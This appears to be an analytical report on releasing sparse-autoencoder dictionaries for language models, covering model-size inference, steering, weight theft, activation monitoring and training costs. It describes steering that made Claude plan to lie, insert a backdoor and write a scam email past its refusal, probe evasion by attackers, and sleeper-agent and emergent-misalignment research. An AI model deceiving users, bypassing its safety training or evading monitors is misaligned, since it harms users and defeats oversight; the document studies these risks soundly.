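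Ellis and colleagues tried to recover the width of 32 open models under the tighter restrictions. Their estimates were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. Reaching useful accuracy typically took about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens. They also used response times to estimate depth and parameter count, with average errors of around 50% for models above 3 billion parameters. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) reports that the way computers round numbers causes a further leak in some interfaces that hide probabilities altogether, and demonstrates it on public models.

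In 2024, a rival could have learned the width of some commercial models for a few hundred dollars, so publishing a dictionary would have added little. Providers have since blocked the cheap method, and even a poor estimate is now expensive, so a dictionary would give rivals more by revealing the exact width.

Outsiders can still estimate a closed model's total size from its answers. Li reasons that a model needs parameters to store facts it can't work out, and therefore asks 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity and calibrates the scores on 93 open models of known size. The estimates could be about three times too high or too low. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) derives conservative lower bounds from how well a model continues well-known texts.

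An exact width would make such estimates more informative. Li's method might put a model at 600 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 200 billion to 1.8 trillion. If a dictionary then revealed a width of 8,192, a dense model would need at least 230 layers to reach even 200 billion parameters, so a rival would reasonably conclude that it was a mixture-of-experts model.

### Facts about a model and the model itself

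Knowing that a model uses a mixture of experts, or has a width of 8,192, may save a rival some guesswork, but it doesn't give the rival a comparable model. Carlini and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, saw no immediate practical consequences even from learning a model's whole final layer. Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2024 that knowing the width would not help a competitor improve its own model. Neither team could see a developer's internal plans, so they may have missed some commercial harm, but nobody has publicly described a serious harm from revealing the width alone.

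Someone who has all of a model's weights can run it, but knowing its width is not enough. In their experiments, Carlini and colleagues extracted the final-layer weights of ada and babbage, checked them with OpenAI and deleted the data. For the two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, they measured the width but did not extract the weights, to keep them secure.

A dictionary contains none of its model's weights, and nobody could rebuild the model from it, even though it can easily hold more numbers than the model does. The one in the file-size example has about 550 billion, roughly eight times as many as a dense model with the same width and 80 layers. If Anthropic replaced every layer in the second half of Claude 3 Sonnet, the activations at the halfway point would stay the same, so training on them would produce the same dictionary. That dictionary therefore can't be used to determine the weights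 of the later layers. The earlier layers do affect the dictionary, but it contains only the directions they write to, not how they turn a sentence into a position along those directions.

Even the final layer's weights, which are the most exposed, are hard to recover from outside. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers before it. They also recovered the final layer only up to an unknown transformation, which left its axes scrambled. In 2025, Finlayson and colleagues removed most of that ambiguity for a model with 1 million parameters and a width of 64. For a model of width 8,192, they estimated that the queries alone would cost over $16 million at the prices of a large commercial model, if the interface allowed them at all. The computation would take thousands of years, although they warn against taking this extrapolation too literally.

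The secrecy argument is stronger for transcoders. A full set, one for every layer, would be an approximate copy of all the model's MLPs. In the formula that Ellis and colleagues use, the MLPs account for about four-fifths of the parameters in each layer. The set wouldn't be a working copy of the model, because it would lack the attention weights and its errors would build up from layer to layer. But it would disclose far more than Anthropic's three dictionaries for the midpoint of Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic could publish those dictionaries and withhold the transcoders it trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku without contradicting itself.

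### Disguising the directions

A lab that worried about the directions could rotate them before publishing. It would choose a secret rotation $R$ and apply it to every direction in the encoder and decoder, and to the decoder's offset. The rotated encoder gives the right answer only for activations that have been through the same rotation:

$$(W_{\text{enc}}R^{\top})(Rx) = W_{\text{enc}}\,x.$$

In the earlier worked example, a rotation could move each vector's last entry to the front. Latent 1's direction would change from (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the activation vector from (1.6, 1.3, 1.0) to (1.0, 1.6, 1.3), but latent 1's score would still be 2.0. Someone who applied the rotated directions to the original activation vector would get 1.58 instead of 2.0 for latent 1, and 1.6 instead of 1.0 for latent 3.

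If the lab rotated a dictionary before releasing it, outsiders would lose very little, since they have no activations to put through the encoder anyway. Rotation leaves every angle unchanged, so they could still compare directions within a dictionary, and between dictionaries if the lab used the same rotation for each. If the lab included its labels, they could also study how named concepts are arranged in Claude.

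They would also struggle to undo the rotation using the model's outputs. Carlini and colleagues prove that no one can recover a typical transformer's final layer exactly from outputs alone, because a developer could transform that layer and adjust the rest of the model so that every output stays the same. An unrotated dictionary might supply some of the missing information about the model's axes, which is probably the best reason to rotate one.

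A rotation doesn't hide the width, because each rotated direction still has D entries. Adding zeros to the directions wouldn't hide it either, since a standard calculation would show that all 33 million of them fit into 8,192 dimensions. Carlini and colleagues suggest a subtler defence for a model's final layer, adding extra dimensions that are too weak to affect the predictions much but strong enough to look real. They used it to make GPT-2 small appear 1,024 wide instead of 768. A lab could try the same with a dictionary and accept slightly distorted angles, but their test does not show whether a disguised dictionary would survive close analysis.

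A rotated dictionary could also become more useful if the lab later shared some activations with approved researchers. The lab could apply the same secret rotation before sending them, and the published encoder would work on them without revealing the model's own axes.

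## What a released dictionary would let people misuse

Fear of misuse is a separate reason for keeping a dictionary private. Someone could use its latents to steer the model towards harmful output, or study them to learn which internal signals the developer monitors. A better understanding of a strong model might also help others build stronger ones, which is the risk Anthropic weighs in its case-by-case publication reviews. These risks depend on different kinds of access to the model, so each needs to be assessed separately.

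### What steering did to Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues looked for latents related to ways a language model can cause harm. They usually gave Claude one or a few prompts on a topic and noted which latents became active. They then set some of these latents to fixed high values and compared the resulting answer with Claude's normal one.

| Latent | Setting, as a multiple of its highest recorded value | What Claude did |
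|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities in code | 5 | Wrote a short program with a memory bug that its normal version did not have |
| Secrecy | 5 | Planned, while "thinking out loud", to lie to the user |
| Scam emails | 10 | Wrote a request for money that it normally refused to write |
| Hatred and slurs | 20 | Alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |
| Internal conflict | 2 | Admitted that it could not really "forget" a word, after normally claiming that it had |

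Raising a latent for backdoors (hidden ways into a computer system) made Claude write one into a program, although it named a variable "socket_backdoor", which a reviewer would almost certainly notice. Claude also wrote a crude scam email that asked for $1,000,000 because of unspecified "unforeseen circumstances". It had been safety-trained to refuse that request, but raising a single latent was enough to bypass the refusal.

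Templeton and colleagues also found a latent for the production of biological weapons. Their discussion of it shows passages that activate the latent but no steered output. They caution against reading much into such latents. A model trained on countless stories of betrayal and flattery will presumably represent both, and models were already known to behave badly when they lack safety training or when someone jailbreaks them. Knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. The same caution applies to the misuse argument, because a latent for biological weapons does not show that Claude contains the knowledge needed to make them, or that raising the latent would produce usable advice.

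Some evidence suggests that steering makes a model's answers less reliable. McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, asked Goodfire's steered Llama about the Andromeda Galaxy while raising a latent for talking like a pirate. At a strength of 0.6, the model spoke like a pirate and got most facts right but the galaxy's size wrong. At 1.0 many facts were wrong, and at 1.4 all of them were. The language model that graded the answers still gave the one at 1.4 a high score, so an automated test of steering can miss such errors.

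Alibaba's researchers had a related problem when they tried to use steering to produce better answers for training. *Qwen-Scope* reports that steering alone could not produce correct answers on tasks that need precise reasoning over many steps, and that it could make the text less fluent. The researchers found it easier to induce bad behaviour than correct answers. Steering therefore looks better suited to producing abuse or crude scams than dependable technical help with something dangerous. These experiments used fairly simple methods, though, and a gentler or better-aimed intervention might reduce accuracy less.

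### Who could do the steering

Gemma, Qwen and Llama have public dictionaries, and anyone who downloads one of these models can steer it by changing its activations. Claude's customers have no access to its activations, so they could not raise the scam-email latent even if Anthropic published the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries.

Labs have published dictionaries for open models and withheld them for closed ones, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they were mainly worried about steering. A lab could still defend this by arguing that a dictionary adds little to the risk of an open model, since people who have the weights can already retrain the model to drop its refusals.

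McGrath and colleagues defend release for a different reason. In December 2024, they did not believe that publishing dictionaries for the leading open models would meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons or persuasion, because the models themselves did not seem capable enough. Anyone releasing a dictionary for a stronger open model would have to make that judgement again. McGrath and colleagues seem to accept this, since they promise to track these risks and develop safety tests as their work scales up. Their argument also gives a lab some reason to treat a dictionary for its most capable model differently, but only if outsiders could get hold of that model.

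### If someone stole the weights

A thief who had Claude's weights could use a published dictionary on them immediately, unless Anthropic had disguised the dictionary's directions. The dictionary would probably save the thief some work. Templeton and colleagues say that a dictionary has to be trained only once, after which a few well-chosen prompts are typically enough to find a relevant latent. In a few case studies, they also built steering directions without a dictionary, by subtracting Claude's activations on one set of examples from those on a contrasting set. Most of these directions failed to change Claude's behaviour as intended, even where the latent had worked, though the team notes that this simpler method may do better with more examples.

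But the theft itself would do most of the damage. A risk report from Anthropic lists real-time classifiers, later monitoring of use, access controls, and security for the weights among its protections against people using its models to make known chemical or biological weapons. If the weights were stolen, that security would already have failed, and a thief running the model on private computers would escape the other three protections. The thief could also retrain the model. A dictionary would be a convenience, possibly a useful one, but the stolen model would be far more dangerous.

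Keeping a dictionary private might not keep it from someone who steals the model's weights, since a thief may well get both if the lab stores them on the same systems. The case for withholding is therefore strongest for a dictionary of a very capable current model, stored separately from the weights. It is much weaker for the dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from early 2024.

### What came with the open releases

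Developers of open dictionaries seem to disagree on whether there is much to guard against. Goodfire took the most visible precautions. Before publishing, it removed latents it considered harmful, most of them related to graphic descriptions of crime, which McGrath and colleagues trace to the chat data used for training. Goodfire took out about 30% of the latents in the dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B and about 3.5% of those for Llama 3.3 70B. These figures include dead latents, which are never active, so they do not show how many Goodfire considered harmful. Safety researchers can request the removed latents, according to Goodfire's model card for the larger dictionary.

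For its hosted steering service, Goodfire also filters what users send and what the model returns. It can't do that for someone who has downloaded the dictionary and runs Llama at home. Deleting a latent from the dictionary also doesn't change Llama, which still has whatever direction the latent represented. Removing latents makes casual misuse less convenient, but it would not stop a determined person with enough computing power to train an unfiltered dictionary on the same model.

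Alibaba relies on prohibiting misuse. *Qwen-Scope* concedes that interpretability research "does not yet provide sufficient safeguards against misuse". It forbids using interpretability tools to interfere with a model's capabilities for non-scientific purposes or to produce harmful content. Violators risk losing their authorisation and being held legally liable. These terms may deter a company, but they are hard to enforce against an anonymous person who already has the files.

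The main text of the Gemma Scope 2 paper does not discuss misuse. McDougall and colleagues released their dictionaries under a licence that allows almost any use with attribution. Like Lieberum and colleagues for the first Gemma Scope, they list finding new jailbreaks, as well as detecting and fixing them, among the projects they hope to support. Google DeepMind evidently sees the search for weaknesses as a benefit of the release. It may also have done an internal risk review that it did not publish.

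In a checklist on responsible release, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states that its published dictionaries and code "pose no meaningful misuse risk". It gives no argument for this claim, which may be reasonable for those dictionaries without being true of every dictionary.

An attacker could also tamper with a dictionary and offer it to people who want to study or steer a model. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) investigates this weakness, using a harmless line of code that prints "Hello World" in place of a real attack. Such tampering would endanger the people who download dictionaries, which gives them a reason to prefer files directly from a lab they trust.

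### Whether a dictionary would expose monitoring

Developers have begun to use activations to catch misuse of deployed models. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that turns activations into a score for something like how dangerous a request is. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was deploying probes on Claude's internal activity to flag potential misuse in real time. Probes are attractive because they need little extra compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that they reuse activations the model has already computed, whereas a text-based monitor needs another language model to process the output.

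Internal signals also matter before release. The Decoder reports that Anthropic plans to make its natural language autoencoders, which put activations into words, a standard part of its audits. It is harder to establish how much live products rely on probes compared with filters that read the text.

People who know what a monitor detects may be able to evade it. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) supports this in general terms, noting that attackers with access to a model's internals can reliably hide unsafe states from probes. A developer therefore has good reason to keep the details of its probes private.

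A released dictionary would not list the probes a developer uses to monitor its models, and developers can build probes without a dictionary. In earlier work on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when they meet a hidden trigger, Anthropic built probes from simple pairs of opposite statements, such as answering yes and no to whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probes predicted when the models would misbehave, scoring above 99% on a scale where 50% is chance, although the statements contained no information about the trigger. A dictionary for those models might have included latents pointing in similar directions, but it would not have shown which direction Anthropic was monitoring or how high a score would raise an alarm.

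The overlap would be greater if a developer built its monitor from the dictionary's own latents. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* lists sparse autoencoders among the designs researchers have used to improve probes, and *Qwen-Scope* suggests latents as possible signals of deception or jailbreaks, but only as future work. If a developer monitored a closed model this way, publishing the dictionary would reveal something about what the model can recognise, though outsiders still couldn't check whether a given request activated a latent. Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet already describes latents for scams, deception and biological weapons, so releasing the dictionary's weights would tell an attacker little more about what Claude can recognise.

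Exposure is a more serious problem for a company that runs an open model and monitors it with published latents, because attackers could study both on their own computers for as long as they liked. The risk is again greatest for models that already have public dictionaries. The company could reduce it by training a separate monitor and keeping it private.

Even a secret monitor may be less dependable than its test results suggest. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points to a detector that scored 0.998 out of 1 but may not have recognised malicious content. If a monitor has learned an accidental pattern in its test data, secrecy will also keep outsiders from finding the mistake, although a developer could reduce this problem by giving a few trusted testers access.

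### Help for people building stronger models

At least one real example supports the concern about capabilities: Anthropic's interpretability work helped inspire the Hyena design. But Hyena appeared in 2023, a year before the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, and its designers drew on published research, so withholding a dictionary's weights would not have prevented that influence. If such influence is the danger, it comes mainly from papers that explain the methods and findings, and both Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs.

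*Qwen-Scope* provides more direct evidence about dictionaries because it reports using them to train models. To stop Qwen from slipping into Chinese, the researchers added a training penalty for unusually high activity in latents for Chinese on text in other languages. With the smaller of two training sets, the share of answers containing unwanted Chinese fell from 0.83% to 0.62% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.68% to 0.31% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The larger model's score rose by 2.4 points on a coding test but fell by 2.1 points on a general knowledge test.

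*Qwen-Scope* describes steering a model into endless repetition so that training could penalise it. This cut repetition much faster than ordinary reinforcement learning. The 30-billion-parameter model also scored 82.4% on a multilingual mathematics test, against 77.6% with ordinary reinforcement learning, but its score for following instructions was about a point lower. The paper concludes that the method does not improve general capability across the board.

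In a third experiment, Alibaba's researchers wrote safety training examples to activate particular latents. Replacing half of a set of 8,000 ordinary safety examples with these raised the model's safety accuracy from 71.75% to 77.75%. The gain came from refusing fewer harmless requests (20.5% instead of 34.5%), while attacks succeeded slightly more often (24% instead of 22%). The dictionary had helped make the chatbot less frustrating to use, which is commercially useful but not a large gain in capability.

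All three methods require running and retraining the model. A rival with Claude's dictionary but not Claude could not use them to improve Claude, and would need a dictionary of its own model to use them there. The rival could copy the recipe, which Alibaba has published. No one can rule out in advance that the arrangement of Claude's latents might also suggest a better way to build a model. So far, though, the evidence that interpretability helps people build better models comes from shared ideas and from dictionaries used with the models they were made for.

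## What dictionaries cost to build for small and large models

Outsiders also suggest cost as a reason so few dictionaries exist for large models, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have written about how much computation the work takes. To build a dictionary, researchers run the model on a large body of text, store the resulting activations, train the dictionary on them (usually several times, with different settings), and label the latents.

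### Collecting and storing activations

The first Gemma Scope is unusually well documented. Lieberum and colleagues trained its smallest dictionaries on 4 billion tokens each, its largest on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion. They collected activations at three sites in each layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after both. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 has a width of 3,584, and they used four bytes for each number. One site in one layer therefore needs

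$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3{,}584 \times 4\ \text{bytes} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes},$$

which is about 104 tebibytes. The whole project filled about 20 pebibytes (a pebibyte is 1,024 tebibytes).

The same calculation roughly estimates what a much larger model would need. Suppose the model has a width of 12,288 and 96 layers, and researchers again record three sites per layer.

| | Gemma 2 9B | Hypothetical large model |
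|---|---|---|
| Width | 3,584 | 12,288 |
| Layers | 42 | 96 |
| One site in one layer | 104 tebibytes | 358 tebibytes |
| Three sites in every layer | About 13 pebibytes | About 100 pebibytes |

A large AI company could store 100 pebibytes, though a university group could not. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes (98 pebibytes) of data to produce Gemma Scope 2 for a family of models with at most 27 billion parameters. The hypothetical model would need almost exactly the same amount.

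Storing activations is also cheaper than running the model again for each new dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs no more than a tenth as much as regenerating them once. But the disks have to be fast. Training a single dictionary on Gemma 2 9B without waiting for data meant reading more than a gibibyte per second, so the team built a system that let several training jobs share the same stream of activations.

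### Training the dictionaries

Building one dictionary for a model of this size takes a modest amount of compute. Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch of 4,096 tokens for a dictionary with about 131,000 latents in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, processing 8 billion tokens takes about 24 hours.

The total computation grows because a full suite needs so many dictionaries. Gemma Scope's main release contains more than 400, covering different models, layers, sites and numbers of latents. Researchers have no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality, so the team also trained several versions of each, with different numbers of active latents per token, bringing the total to more than 2,000. The project used over 20% as much computation as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its language model from 2020.

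The computation needed to train one dictionary also grows in proportion to the model's width. The hypothetical model is 3.4 times as wide as Gemma 2 9B and has 2.3 times as many layers, so training the same suite for it would take about eight times as much computation, even with the same number of latents and tokens per dictionary.

These costs affected which dictionaries Google DeepMind trained. In the first Gemma Scope, it trained dictionaries for the smaller models at all three sites in every layer, but for the 27B model it covered only the residual stream, at three of 46 layers. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of the 27B version of Gemma 3, but the whole project involved training more than 1 trillion parameters.

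Dictionaries that span several layers are more expensive still. Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder needs a separate decoder direction for its own layer and for every later one. A model with $L$ layers therefore needs

$$L + (L-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

blocks of decoder weights, one for each pair of a reading layer and a writing layer. Ten layers need 55 blocks and twenty need 210, so doubling the number of layers almost quadruples the number of parameters. With 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and only 10,000 latents per layer, the decoder would have about 570 billion parameters. Ordinary transcoders with the same number of latents would need about 12 billion for their decoders.

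McDougall and colleagues used code that skips inactive latents, so the extra computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than its square. The parameters still had to fit in memory, so the team split them across many chips. They also saved time by starting the multi-layer dictionaries from finished single-layer ones, and the dictionaries for chat models from those for the base models. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, their multi-layer dictionaries cover just four layers each, presumably because of the resources required.

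### Labelling the latents

The cost of labelling depends mainly on how many latents there are. To test a latent, McDougall and colleagues showed a language model some passages that activated the latent and some that did not, and asked for an explanation. They then gave the model that explanation with a shuffled list of passages and asked which would activate the latent.

This takes two requests per latent, or 32 million requests for a dictionary the size of GPT-4's. If each request used 2,000 tokens at a hypothetical price of $1 per million, the total would be $64,000. A lab could easily afford that for one dictionary, but a suite of hundreds would cost much more.

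Thorough checking takes more compute. Gao and colleagues wanted to check whether explanations were too broad, which requires testing them on many passages where the latent should be inactive. They found this "extremely expensive" when GPT-4 had to predict the activations, so they turned to a method that needs much less compute. It describes latents as short patterns of tokens, but can capture only very simple patterns. In another test, on GPT-2 small, they scored explanations for 400 randomly chosen latents per dictionary instead of all of them.

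A lab can release a dictionary for an open model without paying to label it, because others can do that, as Neuronpedia did for Andy Arditi's gpt-oss dictionaries. For a closed model, the lab would have to label the dictionary itself.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2024

OpenAI and Anthropic studied how dictionaries improve with more computation. Their results suggested that a large model would need a very large dictionary, and that each further improvement would take more computation than the last.

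Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries on a series of models that shared GPT-4's design but differed in size. With 32 active latents per token, larger models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error. Adding latents also reduced the error more slowly for larger models. A lab that moves to a bigger model therefore has to train a wider dictionary with more latents, and usually has more layers to cover.

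For GPT-4 itself, they fitted a formula to the error they could achieve with a given amount of computation:

$$\text{error} = 0.09 + 0.056 \times C^{-0.084}$$

Here $C$ is the computation used for the dictionary, as a fraction of what OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-4. Always guessing the average activation would give an error of 1. The 0.09 is the error that would remain however much computation the lab used. Ten times as much computation removes only about 18% of the error above 0.09, and halving that excess would take nearly 4,000 times as much. But the runs in their plot used only roughly a billionth to a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining computation, so the formula is an unreliable guide to much larger ones.

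"Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders" describes a dictionary with 16 million latents that OpenAI trained on GPT-4's activations. OpenAI divided the dictionary's weights into 512 parts to train it, but did not have enough compute to continue until it stopped improving. When the dictionary's output replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

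The same dictionary scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage from replacing the model's activations with the dictionary's output to the damage from setting them to zero. Zeroing the activations ruins the model's predictions, so even a poor dictionary looks good. Gao and colleagues preferred the comparison with pretraining compute because it shows how much ability the model loses in absolute terms.

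OpenAI estimated that a full map of the concepts in a leading model might need billions or trillions of latents. Gao and colleagues found that, for GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training a dictionary grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65. At that rate, going from 16 million latents to 1 billion, about 60 times as many, would take about 14 times as many tokens. Since computation grows with both latents and tokens, it would rise more than 800-fold. Gao and colleagues warn that this trend must break at some point, because each latent would eventually get almost no training examples, so the true figure could be higher.

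Added latents are also not always useful. About 65% of the latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary, almost 22 million, were dead. The encoder still computes a score for each of them on every token, although they contribute nothing to the reconstruction. Some may represent things too rare to appear in Anthropic's test sample, but this seems unlikely to explain all of them.

Only 7% of latents died in the 16-million-latent dictionary that Gao and colleagues built for GPT-4, although up to 90% died in some of their experiments without countermeasures. They started each latent with the same direction in the encoder and the decoder, and trained dead latents to predict whatever the active ones had missed. This training increased the computation by only about 10%. The 65% figure therefore reflects Anthropic's method in early 2024 more than a fixed property of large models, and Templeton and colleagues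 expected better training procedures to reduce it.

"Scaling Monosemanticity", Anthropic's 2024 paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, says its dictionaries were probably orders of magnitude short of capturing every feature, even at the one layer it studied. According to the paper, finding every feature in every layer would take much more computation than training the model did. It calls this untenable and says the field needs much more efficient algorithms.

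The cost is a strong reason not to expect a complete dictionary for any large model. It explains less well why labs haven't released partial ones, since both labs trained dictionaries that were incomplete but good enough to write about.

### Cheaper methods since then

Some of these costs have fallen. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) shows that dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B can reuse a smaller stock of activations instead of taking fresh ones throughout training. Each dictionary was trained on 1.28 billion tokens' worth of activations, counting repeats. One with about 16,000 latents came within half a percentage point of the best result for variance explained when it used 20 million stored activations 64 times each. One with 128,000 latents needed 160 million, used eight times each, to come within the same margin.

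An eightfold saving would cut the hypothetical large model's storage from about 100 pebibytes to less than 13. It would also reduce the cost of running the model, because researchers would need to collect fewer activations. The cost of training the dictionary would not change, because training would still take the same number of steps.

The saving may also be smaller for very large dictionaries. In Koriagin and colleagues' experiments, doubling the number of latents required roughly twice as many different activations. If that pattern held, a dictionary with 16 million latents would need about 20 billion, half the 40 billion that OpenAI used. The experiments covered only much smaller dictionaries, so the real saving could be larger or smaller.

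Researchers can also avoid training a separate dictionary for each level of sparsity. *AdaptiveK* (2025) describes a dictionary that varies the number of active latents with the complexity of the text. On Gemma 2 2B, training conventional dictionaries at six sparsity levels would take more than six times as long as training one adaptive dictionary. If the approach works as well on other models, a release like Gemma Scope might need hundreds of dictionaries instead of thousands.

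An academic group can now afford to train a single dictionary for a small model. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports training one for a single layer of Qwen3-1.7B in 29 hours on four Nvidia A100 chips, or 116 chip-hours. At a hypothetical $2 per chip-hour, that is $232. Training one for each of thirty layers would cost about $7,000. A dictionary for another Qwen model of similar size took 352 chip-hours on the same text, so such estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of three.

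Newer methods do not always reduce the computation needed for training. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes one that is more likely to find the same latents when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. It takes more computation to train than standard SAEs because it finds the active latents for each activation through repeated calculation instead of a single pass through the encoder. This step takes up about 69% of the training computation. A lab that wants more dependable latents may therefore use up some of the computation that other improvements save.

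*Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey from January 2026, still describes computation as a major barrier to wider use of SAEs. It notes that researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, and often for several sites within a layer, so the expense can limit SAEs to a few layers or models. The 2024 estimates probably overstate the cost of a given dictionary today, but nobody appears to have shown that a complete dictionary for a leading model is now affordable.

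### Training costs and release costs

Cost is a good explanation for why dictionary suites covering every layer exist mainly for small models. A developer with a fixed budget can cover all of a small model or a few layers of a large one, and Google DeepMind made roughly this choice for Gemma 2. Cost may also explain why nobody has announced a dictionary for some recent flagship models. Their developers may have preferred to use the computation for something else and never trained one.

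The cost of training can't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic withheld dictionaries they had already trained when they published their studies, because withholding the weights recovered none of the money. The remaining expenses would have been hosting the files, preparing them for outsiders, reviewing the release and perhaps answering questions.

Hosting is cheap, because a lab can publish a dictionary without the stored activations used to train it. At the hypothetical width of 8,192, Anthropic's largest dictionary would take up one tebibyte. Storing it would cost $25 a month, or $300 a year, plus the cost of downloads. The trillion parameters that Google DeepMind trained for Gemma Scope 2 would take up at least two terabytes. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, already hosts that release.

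Preparing the files takes more effort. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* offers the weights, an interactive demonstration on Neuronpedia and a tutorial that runs in a browser. McDougall and colleagues adapted the tutorial from the one for the first Gemma Scope, and they thank three people for help with the demonstrations, tools for researchers and teaching materials. OpenAI and Anthropic had already done some equivalent work by building feature browsers, and OpenAI had also prepared code and weights for its GPT-2 small dictionaries. A lab could also release the weights with little documentation and no promise of support.

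Review could be the largest remaining expense. Anthropic staff, possibly senior ones, would have to consider what a Claude dictionary reveals about the model and how people might misuse it. But this work is necessary only because of concerns about secrecy, misuse and competition, so the expense is not a separate reason for withholding a dictionary.

High training costs are, if anything, a reason to release dictionaries. Lieberum and colleagues published Gemma Scope partly because the expense of training a full suite of them was limiting research outside industry. Any group that downloads one of these dictionaries avoids paying to train its own. This argument is much weaker for a closed model because outsiders could hardly use its dictionary. If nobody at the lab expected much benefit from a release, needing even a modest amount of staff time might be enough to prevent it.

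## What labs gain by releasing some dictionaries and keeping others

A lab that has already trained a dictionary will presumably publish it if it expects to gain more than it loses. The developer of an open model benefits from some of the work that outsiders do with the dictionary. If the model is closed, the developer would gain so little from publishing that even a small worry about competition might prevent a release.

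### Free research on open models

Google DeepMind has been fairly explicit about the work it wants from others. Besides the audits and jailbreak studies already mentioned, McDougall and colleagues want researchers to look for discrepancies between a model's written reasoning and its internal state. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, asked for work on the dictionaries themselves. They wanted projects that find the cause of a known flaw in SAEs and test whether a change to the training fixes it. They also wanted better ways to measure the limits of SAEs, and ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality with much less compute.

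One such flaw is feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to activate on inputs that a more specific latent already represents. A latent for dogs might be inactive on the word "poodle" because another latent represents poodles. Smith and colleagues singled out Matryoshka SAEs as a promising fix. This method trains nested portions of the dictionary to each reconstruct the activations on their own, which encourages the smallest portion to keep the general concepts. Google DeepMind then used the method for Gemma Scope 2, and McDougall and colleagues say it fixes certain flaws found in the first Gemma Scope.

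Google DeepMind has also benefited from a competitor's work. McDougall and colleagues cite Anthropic's research on attribution graphs for the cross-layer transcoders in Gemma Scope 2. Anthropic's public library for drawing those graphs uses Gemma Scope transcoders in its Gemma 2 examples. By releasing those transcoders, Google DeepMind made it easier for Anthropic to build a tool that helps people study Gemma.

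A public dictionary can also attract users to an open model. Smith and colleagues point out that someone could use Gemma 2 and its dictionaries to look for faults in a dataset before training a larger model on it, because the aim is to understand the data rather than the model. Gemma could be useful even to people who mainly work with other models. Nobody appears to have measured how many users Gemma has gained this way, and most people choosing an open model probably care more about its quality and size.

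Publishing also helps a lab hire and keep researchers, who build their careers on work that others can see. After Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules, one researcher told the Financial Times that not being allowed to publish is "a career killer", according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Some scientists left directly because of the tighter rules. But a paper may help a researcher's career almost as much as a dictionary does, so this is a better reason to publish findings than weights.

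The gain in reputation is harder to measure. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's focus on safety has helped it win business from large companies, though safety covers far more than interpretability. Investors may care less than customers do. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* describes a preprint study of 317 AI companies valued at more than $1 billion, which found practically no correlation (0.017) between valuation and number of papers. But it counted papers, not released tools, and most of these companies are very different from OpenAI or Anthropic.

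### How developers use their private dictionaries

OpenAI has trained a dictionary with about 2 million latents on its closed model GPT-4o. Its researchers used the dictionary to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly more generally. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* compares the activity of latents before and after training on bad advice. The researchers found that several of the latents whose activity rose most relate to misaligned personas and contribute to the bad behaviour, while several of those whose activity fell most relate to helpful assistants and contribute to good behaviour.

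This could help a company that fine-tunes models. If a latent for a misaligned persona became more active during training, the company could investigate before customers saw the result. OpenAI has continued in this direction with *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), which tries to trace bad answers to the latents that helped produce them.

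Anthropic analyses its models' internals as part of its testing before release. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (a document on the model's abilities and risks) has about 25 pages on this work. In one set of experiments, Anthropic suppressed Claude's internal representations of being tested and examined how its behaviour changed. Not all of this research needs a dictionary, but Anthropic lists SAE "features" among the practical tools it tried in assessing Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

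Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls Claude Mythos Preview the company's most capable frontier model to date. Third-party notes on that document, *White-Box Interpretability*, describe a dictionary trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model, with latents including "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Related notes, *Section 4b*, describe an automated system that periodically sampled transcripts from the later stages of Claude's training and used latents for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

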